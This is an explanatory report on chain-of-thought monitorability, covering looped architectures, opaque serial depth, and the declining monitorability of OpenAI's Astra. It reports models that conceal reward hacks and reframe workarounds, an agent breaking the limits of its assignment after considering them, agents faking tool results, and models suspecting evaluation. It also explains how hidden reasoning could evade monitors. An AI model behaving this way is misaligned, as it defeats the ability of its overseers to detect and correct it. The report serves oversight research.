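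These findings don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's results on reinforcement learning. A capable monitor may be able to extract the facts from prose that a person would find exhausting, so monitorability can hold steady while the reasoning gets harder for people to read unaided. Garbled reasoning also isn't the norm, given how legible Emmons and colleagues found the reasoning they scored.

### Deliberate disguise

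A model might also disguise its reasoning on purpose. As a proxy for the ability to do this, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* used over 13,000 tasks to test whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were breaking the instruction, but they still failed to follow it afterwards.

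In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, although the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning reduced control, and reinforcement learning cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score to less than a tenth of what it had been. A large model that reasons briefly, which is the hardest kind to monitor on OpenAI's main tests, is therefore also better able to disguise its reasoning by this measure. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control slightly. OpenAI doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low. It began reporting control for new models with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

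## Recurrent depth: more computation between written words

How much of its reasoning a model writes down depends partly on its training and partly on how much its architecture requires. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that an ordinary transformer can't carry out a long chain of reasoning without putting some of it into text. A design called recurrent depth, or looping, weakens that constraint by letting a model do more computation before each word it writes.

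### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer processes each token from its lowest layer to its highest. Attention also lets each layer use information from earlier tokens, but only information that had reached that layer. Information from a higher layer can therefore reach a lower one only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next token.

A model with 32 layers can thus take at most 32 layers' worth of steps in a row before it has to write something, however long its prompt is. It can do a lot of work in parallel within those layers, but that doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before, as in Xin's box-swapping task. None of the Qwen3 models in that experiment could follow four or more swaps without written steps. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 also conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector at the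 top layer holds thousands of numbers.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The architecture guarantees only that some of the information the model needs passes through the text. Whether people can understand it depends on training, and models tend to use words as people do because they learn from human writing. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write harmless-looking steps and keep the incriminating ones internal, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They also warn that models designed to reason in internal vectors might not have to write down any of their thoughts.

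### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing anything readable along the way. The Google DeepMind team based the measure on circuit depth, from complexity theory, instead of counting layers, because it is unclear what counts as one layer in an unfamiliar design.

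One way to measure a computation's depth is to break it into gates, each of which performs one simple operation on at most two numbers, and count the gates along the longest path. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so they add no depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps: four sums of pairs, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

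Someone then has to mark which points in the computation people can read. The opaque serial depth is the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a lookup table, which would need few steps but would be too large to exist. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so researchers calculate an upper bound from the network's actual architecture.

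When every token counts as readable, this bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gives a simpler formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4·⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

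The brackets mean rounding up, and context length is the number of tokens the model can use at once. Redwood lets each gate do more, so its figures tend to be lower than Google DeepMind's for the same network. For a hypothetical model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context length of 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 12 and 17. Each layer therefore adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, giving the whole model a depth of 2,624. Running all the layers twice before each token doubles the depth to 5,248.

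| Design, using the same 32 layers | Layer passes between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 32 | 2,624 |
| Middle 16 layers run twice | 48 | 3,936 |
| All layers run twice | 64 | 5,248 |
| All layers run 32 times | 1,024 | 83,968 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps fed back as vectors instead of tokens | 32,000 | 2,624,000 |

Doubling the model's width would roughly quadruple its parameters but raise its depth by only 5%. Developers can therefore make ordinary transformers much larger without enabling much more unwritten serial reasoning. Among open models with a readable chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000 and little growth in depth in recent years. Looping, by contrast, adds depth without adding parameters.

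A low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the text, because depth measures how much reasoning could go unwritten between tokens, not how informative the tokens are. Redwood deliberately counts tokens as readable even if training has garbled them, so that a developer can calculate the depth before training starts.

### How a looped model works

The idea of running the same layers repeatedly goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The best-known recent version comes from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), in which Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architecture, describes how it produces each token:

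1. Two initial layers process the text so far.
2. Their output goes into a stack of four shared layers.
3. The stack's result goes back into the same four layers, together with the output of the initial layers, so the model doesn't lose track of the input. This repeats for a set number of loops.
4. Two final layers turn the result into a prediction, and the model writes a token.

With 32 loops, each token makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer passes using the weights of only eight layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Scores on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and coding scores kept improving with more. The model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation between one word and the next.

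Later designs mostly use fewer loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model a little, but not enough to justify the extra compute and less stable training. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. Other designs use a small router that sets how many loops each token gets.

### What looping saves

Looping saves parameters. Nanbeige stores the weights of 22 layers but performs the computation of 44. About a quarter of its 3 billion parameters are in the input and output tables, which aren't looped, so a version with 44 separate layers would have about 5.25 billion. Looping therefore cuts the stored weights by about 43%.

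Reusing layers doesn't save compute compared with a larger model that has separate layers for each pass, because every pass takes as much compute as a separate layer would. It also doesn't shrink the other main use of memory, the cache of attention keys and values for earlier tokens, because each pass needs its own entries. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set of entries between both passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate entries.

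A version with 44 separate layers would probably also be more capable. To compare models at equal capability, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight passes through a shared block. They kept the total number of layer passes at 20, so models of the same width needed about the same compute per token. They then fitted a scaling law in which a looped model's effective size is

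effective parameters = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N_rec the number in the repeated block, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, a repeated pass would be as good as a separate block, and if φ were 0, it would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes through a block are worth about 1.9 separate blocks but use as much compute as four.

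In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary model with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. At equal capability, looping saves about 29% of the parameters and increases training compute by about 70%. A developer who refuses to loop such models therefore uses less training compute but needs more memory. Looping's disadvantage in training compute persisted in a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest models in the main experiment.

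These are dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. *SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other groups, reaches the opposite result for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Designers can therefore add parameters without adding much compute per token.

*SMELT* uses this freedom to make a fairer comparison. One of its ordinary models has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs its middle six layers twice. To offset the extra compute, *SMELT* reduces the width to 1,056, then raises the number of experts to 288 to make up for the parameters this removes. The two models end up with nearly equal compute per token and total parameters, and adjusted attention heads keep their caches about the same size. The looped models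 had lower loss at every size tested, up to 54 billion parameters excluding embeddings. The dense looped models may have done worse because they had fewer parameters, rather than because of the looping itself.

The team reports the share of training compute that looping saves at equal loss. If that share is s, an ordinary model needs 1/(1 − s) times as much compute as a looped one, which is the compute multiplier for not looping. In the table, sparsity is roughly the share of a model's parameters that it doesn't use on a given token, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

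| Looped model's training compute (operations) | 85% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 97% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.11 (1.01–1.28) | 1.08 (1.03–1.18) | 1.07 (1.04–1.16) |
| 10²¹ | 1.22 (1.09–1.39) | 1.19 (1.11–1.33) | 1.17 (1.09–1.33) |
| 10²² (extrapolated) | 1.31 (1.09–1.72) | 1.26 (1.00–1.92) | 1.24 (1.00–2.04) |

These multipliers are far below the 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers, but the central estimates suggest that the extra compute needed to avoid looping grows with scale. The looped models' excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.250, compared with 0.237 for ordinary models. But the intervals overlap, the team trained each configuration only once, and Llama 3.1 405B used about 17,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The fit also gives the looped models a loss floor 0.005 nats higher, which the team attributes to noise. If the difference were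 real, looped models would need more compute than ordinary ones to reach the same loss at a large enough scale.

Loss may also understate what a developer gives up by not using looping. The looped models did better on downstream benchmarks than their loss predicted, and their gains on training text were largest for code. But Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between their dense models on mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tasks, so it isn't clear that looping generally helps reasoning beyond its effect on loss.

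Fortune has reported much larger savings. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) writes that studies have shown looped models matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which would be a multiplier of 2 to 10. Kahn does not name the studies, and neither scaling experiment supports the figure. *SMELT* points out that many earlier comparisons held the number of parameters fixed and let the looped model use more compute, which makes looping look more efficient than it is.

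The saving in *SMELT* comes with greater opaque depth. Running half the layers twice adds 50% more layer passes between tokens, which is 50% more opaque depth by Redwood's formula. At the same compute, an ordinary model with 18 layers had higher loss than one with 12, but the looped model did best with 18 passes. Looping therefore gives developers an incentive to build models with more room for unwritten reasoning.

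The incentive seems to weaken quickly, at least in small models. With compute held fixed, three or four passes gave higher loss than two, because the team had to make the model narrower to keep compute the same. *SMELT* cites another team that also found two passes best in models of 6 and 20 billion parameters. It also cites Prairie and colleagues, who held the number of parameters fixed instead and found that the best number of passes grew with training compute. A developer short of memory may therefore want more passes than one short of compute.

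### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth. According to a forum post from the next day, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the design to that of Geiping and colleagues and said that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that if the news was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

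OpenAI has confirmed less than this. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of the computation graph for its current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks Astra very likely has loops, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping. That would amount to confirmation, but Pachocki's post mentions only depth. The newsletter Understanding AI treats the looping as established.

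The number of loops is also unconfirmed. The forum post's guess is three or four, which assumes that a looped model starts from fewer layers than GPT-4 had. OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders can't convert the factor of two into a layer count.

If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra can do about as much computation between tokens as earlier models. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as one that runs 64 layers once, and the forum post suggests that the looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights limits what each pass can do. Pachocki did say that chain-of-thought monitoring was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", but for reasons that don't depend on architecture. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors, but the tests don't establish whether looping is the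 cause.

Some critics don't consider a factor of two small. Redwood estimates that doubling depth through looping would match years of growth in ordinary models. The forum post cites an experiment in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, but the researchers aren't confident in the figure, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones. Joey Yudelson, however, roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on a test of hidden sabotage. Extra depth might therefore let a model solve many more problems without written reasoning, but not make it much better at deceiving an overseer.

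### Whether the depth limit will hold

After Pachocki's statement, Greenblatt worried that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI has set to a low number of loops for now but could easily turn up. Getting more depth from an ordinary transformer requires training a deeper model, which is slow and expensive. A developer might instead do most of a looped model's training with few loops and then increase the number, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. Geiping and colleagues' model can run with 64 loops, but it was trained with varying numbers of loops. OpenAI has not said whether Astra can use more loops than it does now, or whether that would improve its performance.

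The number of loops that would be dangerous is also uncertain. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute consulted experts on circuit complexity, who told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. The forum post argues that a model may need to plan only part of a deception silently. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents faked the results of tool calls in their own transcripts. A model that silently worked out how to do this well could then do the rest of its reasoning inside the faked calls, where a monitor might miss it. The post's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough for a robust plan of this kind, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

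Another concern is that sharing memory between loops could remove the depth limit. If every loop has its own cache entries, the first loop on a new token can read only what the first loop produced for earlier tokens, so information can't move from later loops to earlier ones. But a designer can save memory by making loops reuse the same entries, as in a scheme Geiping and colleagues describe. With five sets of entries and ten loops, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop on the next token then reads the sixth loop's result and builds on it.

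Each token can therefore add about five loops to an unbroken internal chain. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 5,000 loops long, even though no token gets more than ten. The written words could be filler, and the argument that long reasoning must pass through text would no longer hold. The strict definition of opaque serial depth would count this whole chain, because it includes every path that avoids a readable point. Pachocki didn't specify whether his figure covers a whole answer or a single token. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra's cache works, and nothing public shows that Astra shares entries in this way. Nanbeige's experience suggests that sharing can hurt performance.

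Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other developers following OpenAI and going further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Irving and Pachocki all co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak and Balesni, so people who agreed on the value of written reasoning now disagree about how much depth is safe.

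Korbak and Balesni had joined OpenAI by then, and at first said similar things to Pachocki. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, another co-author. Understanding AI reports that the three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring, and that Korbak believes he lost his job because of this. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In an open letter, the three argued that OpenAI and other frontier companies should not make changes that further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety.

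## GPT-6 Astra: how much reasoning now goes unwritten

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had found most leading models fairly easy to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests, because Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information about what the model is doing.

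### Shorter reasoning with less evidence

OpenAI ran the same three kinds of test as in December 2025, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The monitor saw the chain of thought alone, the actions and answers alone, or everything. When it saw only the chain of thought, its average g-mean² was lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Its score for Astra was also lower at most lengths when it saw everything, but higher when it saw only actions and answers.

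That improvement is partly real. On two tests that add something to the prompt, Astra's final answers mentioned the addition more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But OpenAI attributes two of the other gains to the monitor misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol, in one case because of just two missed examples.

Most of the fall in chain-of-thought monitorability comes from shorter reasoning. At the same effort setting, Astra tends to write less than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing, which leaves the monitor without enough evidence. At medium effort, where Astra's reasoning is much shorter, it scored lower on almost every test.

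OpenAI compared the two models at equal reasoning length to separate the effect of brevity from other causes. On three tests, including one of impossible coding tasks, the gap in monitorability largely closed when both models reasoned at length. Astra stayed harder to monitor on two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these cases, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change.

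Wording also made a difference. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra scored worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when both reasoned briefly and at equal length. Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

A developer can therefore recover much of the lost monitorability by having Astra write more. This is a form of monitorability tax, because Astra has to run at a higher effort setting to produce as much text as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the per-test comparisons behind this conclusion can rest on very little data. For tests of whether a behaviour occurred, OpenAI reports results based on as few as three real cases. With only three, each case changes the detection rate by 33 percentage points.

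### What Astra can do without writing

OpenAI also tested Astra with its reasoning switched off. The model could do a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors, including some that require an immediate numeric answer. These numeric tasks give the clearest evidence of unwritten reasoning, because the model cannot move its working into a tool call or the text of the answer. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer this setting to users, but the empty chains of thought in its other tests show that Astra sometimes writes no reasoning even when it can.

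Researchers can express a model's ability to reason without written steps as a time horizon. They measure each problem's difficulty by how long a person needs to solve it, then find the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model solves half of the problems that take a person two minutes, its horizon is about two minutes, however long the model itself spends on them. Mathematics problems suit this measure because many have a single number as the answer.

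According to OpenAI, evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this horizon may have grown about tenfold. A longer horizon means that a model can solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning for the monitor to read.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary text about something else. Astra should therefore still write out steps for tasks too hard for it to do silently, as Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025.

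On 2 December 2026, AISI published a broader assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which draws on its tests of frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI had warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. Its accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that overseers need to follow what an agent is doing and to work out, after an incident, what happened; unwritten reasoning makes both tasks harder.

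Earlier models also left out things that influenced their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may overstate how much the written reasoning left out. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

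Models have also gained much more control over what they write in their reasoning since March 2026, when OpenAI found that frontier models had little. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models OpenAI released in November, that the overall decline continued in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Four influences on monitorability

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of why this is happening. Its authors include Pachocki and Korbak, who did the work before his dismissal. The study examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The team looked at two proxies for monitorability rather than measuring it directly: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes.

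| Influence | Effect OpenAI found | What a developer would have to do to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining quality | A better base model reasons better without written steps | Accept a base model that predicts text less well |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without written steps | Give up those changes and whatever they save |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase control over the chain of thought | Change the training and check that capability survives |
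| Model-generated data | It can increase control over the chain of thought | Filter, replace or use less of the data |

The last column is this report's inference from the study's findings. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought "as we scale toward more intelligent systems", but it calls the two measures imperfect proxies.

The first proxy measures what a model *could* leave unwritten. A person who can do a sum mentally may still write out the steps, and a developer might be able to train a model to do the same. The second proxy has a similar weakness, as Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. An increase in either measure therefore means that a model has more room to become hard to monitor, but does not prove that it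 has become so.

With Astra, however, both proxies rose while scores on OpenAI's direct tests of monitorability fell. This makes the forecast more credible than the proxies alone would. But this is only one comparison between two generations, and several parts of OpenAI's training may have changed between them, so the size of the next decline is hard to predict.

### Why better pretraining matters

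Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, reports log-perplexity on the company's own evaluation text of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical probabilities on the right token of about 37%, 40% and more than 45%. Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with the move from fluent conversation to useful chains of thought and then to major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics.

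The timing fits the idea that better pretraining reduced the need for written steps. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the published graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which gives a monitor plenty to read. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. A model with a stronger base can solve more problems without writing out the steps, as larger models had already done in Xin's two-swap tasks.

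This is only a correlation, and the graph has problems. Models divide text into tokens differently, which can change the score, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out text for the test.

Developers can lower pretraining loss with better algorithms and data as well as with more compute. More efficient training could therefore make models harder to monitor without making them any bigger.

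### How much a developer could reverse

OpenAI's summary of the November study gives the direction of each effect but not how much each contributed to Astra's decline. The decline can still be roughly divided in two, because the system card distinguishes Astra's reduced "propensity" to put its reasoning into words from its reduced "necessity" to do so. A developer may be able to change a model's propensity to write through training or a higher effort setting, but reducing what the model can do without writing would probably mean making it less capable.

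Brevity accounts for most of the measured gap, and longer reasoning closes much of it, so most of the decline in the non-adversarial tests looks recoverable if the model writes more tokens. The tenfold increase in Astra's silent horizon looks much harder to reverse. Longer reasoning may also be less informative than it looks if the model writes the steps after it has found the answer.

Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which could explain some of that tenfold increase. At the forum post's rate, doubling the number of layers multiplies task length by about six. If Astra were twice as deep as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that would leave a factor of about 1.6 unexplained, or more if repeated layers help less than new ones. But this is only a guide to the possible size of the effect, because Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's.

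The evidence suggests that training increased Astra's control over its reasoning. This control grew especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Differences between companies suggest that scale isn't the only cause. Cheng (2026) observes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that even weaker Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's models.

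Cheng also quotes a Google experiment, reported in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, that shows how much one training choice can matter. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the intended task) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

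Developers can avoid this kind of loss by excluding the reasoning from the reward. They may also be able to repair damaged reasoning. Anwar and colleagues did so in models whose reasoning they had deliberately damaged, and their method also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses from undamaged models. They have not shown that it would work on a model like Astra, where part of the problem is that the model can now work without writing out its reasoning.

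Inc. Russia lists the wish to save compute among the reasons for the loss of transparency, alongside architecture, training methods and growing capability. A company that answers millions of requests pays for every extra token, so even a reversible loss may persist if nobody wants to pay to reverse it.

### Whether reading the reasoning still helps

The chain of thought still helps monitors, even with lower monitorability. In the tests on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that could read it generally did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions, as OpenAI had also found in December 2025.

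A model's reasoning can reveal what it knew when it acted. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and examined a subset of runs in which it was more likely to exceed its assignment. In every run in that subset, Astra considered the assignment's limits in its reasoning, and it still often broke them. A monitor with access only to the actions could have recorded the violations, but not that Astra had considered the limits first.

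Models also still write down suspicions that they are being tested. Exame reports that in a November OpenAI study, six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work. Evaluators can use these written suspicions to recognise when good behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, which they could rarely do from actions alone.

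But more text can mislead a monitor. In another AISI simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card does not explain the increase or give the number of records. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning.

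The increase is large enough to matter even without a figure for false alarms. A monitor that catches 49% of violations can have a g-mean² of at most 0.49. The version that saw only actions caught 81%, so it would beat that maximum if it cleared more than about 60% of harmless records. A developer can guard against this by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, ideally with a model from a different family, although this gives the monitors more to read.

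### OpenAI's position

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) used the title phrase to describe what pretraining creates, a system with capabilities that are hard to predict. Reinforcement learning and other methods then draw those capabilities out. On this account, the chain of thought is a way of using that system, and people who can read the text don't necessarily understand the system.

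*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a forum commentary, summarises Pachocki's essay as arguing that AI systems will likely start improving themselves within a few years and that nobody is prepared for the consequences. It also describes his earlier statements about Astra's architecture as an attempt to prevent a race to the bottom on monitorability.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because it considers a model's alignment the main protection against harmful behaviour, and monitoring an additional layer. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, but also stresses the need for ways to check alignment without the chain of thought.

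That need is pressing because OpenAI uses the chain of thought to judge its alignment results. Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 50.6% of its samples at Astra's highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment. If future models still treat tasks as possible evaluations but stop writing this down, evaluators will find it harder to tell which results to discount.

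*Astra is hard to monitor*, another forum commentary, praises OpenAI's openness but argues that the company plays down how much monitorability has declined. OpenAI expects that if it declines similarly in future generations, the company would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

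Pachocki has since proposed that the whole industry adopt such limits. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree on thresholds based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past a threshold until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding or monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

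## What a legibility requirement would cost future developers

Pachocki's thresholds would tie further training to progress in understanding models, but they don't specify how developers should make that progress. A law, an industry standard or a large customer's contract could be more specific, requiring developers to interpret a stated share of each finished model, to build models from legible parts, or to keep reasoning in readable text and limit the hidden computation between words. These requirements impose different costs, and a trend that makes one cheaper to meet may not make the others cheaper.

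### Interpreting a finished model

A developer that only has to interpret its finished model can train it however it likes. After training, it has to spend compute and labour on interpretation and delay the release until that work is done. It has to repeat the work for each new model, except where labels from an earlier model still apply.

The cost to developers depends heavily on how the rule defines coverage. If the rule required 95% coverage, OpenAI's dictionary for one layer of GPT-4 would pass by one common measure (98.2%) but fail by equivalent training compute (10%).

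Larger models also need larger dictionaries. In the GPT-4 experiments, the compute needed to train a dictionary grew as the number of features to the power 1.65. If that relation held for a model trained with five times the compute, the dictionary's share of the developer's compute would rise only if the model needed more than about 2.7 times as many features. How quickly the required number of features grows at the frontier is unknown, so the share could rise or fall.

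According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, for debugging and alignment. Starting before training ends could shorten the wait before release, but the analysis would still require labour. It also offers limited protection for now. Understanding AI observes that research on models' internals has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising their behaviour.

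### Building models from legible parts

A legibility requirement would increase the compute needed for training. Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense models. A concept layer like Steerling's probably adds far less, but the amount is unknown because Guide Labs has not trained an ordinary model of the same size for comparison.

A regulator would have to specify which parts of a model must be legible. A rule that accepted Steerling's design might be affordable because that design leaves most of the model unchanged. Weight sparsity, by contrast, applies throughout the network, and the only estimate of its cost comes from very small models.

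### Keeping reasoning in readable text

Developers who can't use deep loops would give up some efficiency. The extrapolated estimates in *SMELT* imply that avoiding loops takes about 1.24 to 1.31 times the training compute, with wide uncertainty. They might also need more memory to run a model of the same ability. If the rule also requires informative reasoning, the developer pays to generate extra text with every answer for as long as the model is in use.

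A limit on depth is fairly easy to apply, because a developer can calculate a design's depth before training it. But a better-pretrained model could still solve more problems within that limit without writing out its reasoning. A minimum score on monitorability tests would address this, but developers would find it much harder to predict what meeting it would require. They might be able to meet it by running the model at higher effort, or they might have to accept a weaker base model.

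Such a rule would also have to specify who can read the reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to avoid pressure to make the text look acceptable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training on it. A law that made companies show users the full reasoning could bring that pressure back. Giving only auditors access would reduce this risk, but the public would then depend on what the auditors publish.

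### From compute to months

For a developer in a race, a compute multiplier is easier to judge as a delay. Effective compute is the amount of training compute, adjusted for better algorithms and data that achieve more with each operation. Suppose it grows by a factor of g every year for all developers. If legible models have a compute multiplier of m, their developer has to wait until its effective compute has grown m-fold to match what an unconstrained rival with the same budget can train today. After t years it has grown by g to the power t, so

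delay in months = 12 · ln(m) / ln(g)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A multiplier of 2 then delays developers by about 3 months, and a multiplier of 100 by about 20 months. These growth rates are illustrative. The table also shows fivefold growth, the rate if efficiency stopped improving, and fiftyfold growth.

| Compute multiplier | Where a multiplier of this size appears | Months behind at 5× a year | At 15× | At 50× |
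|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | Avoiding loops, lowest extrapolated estimate | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Avoiding loops, near the top of the same estimate's interval | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | Running GPT-4 with one layer limited to its dictionary features | 17.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
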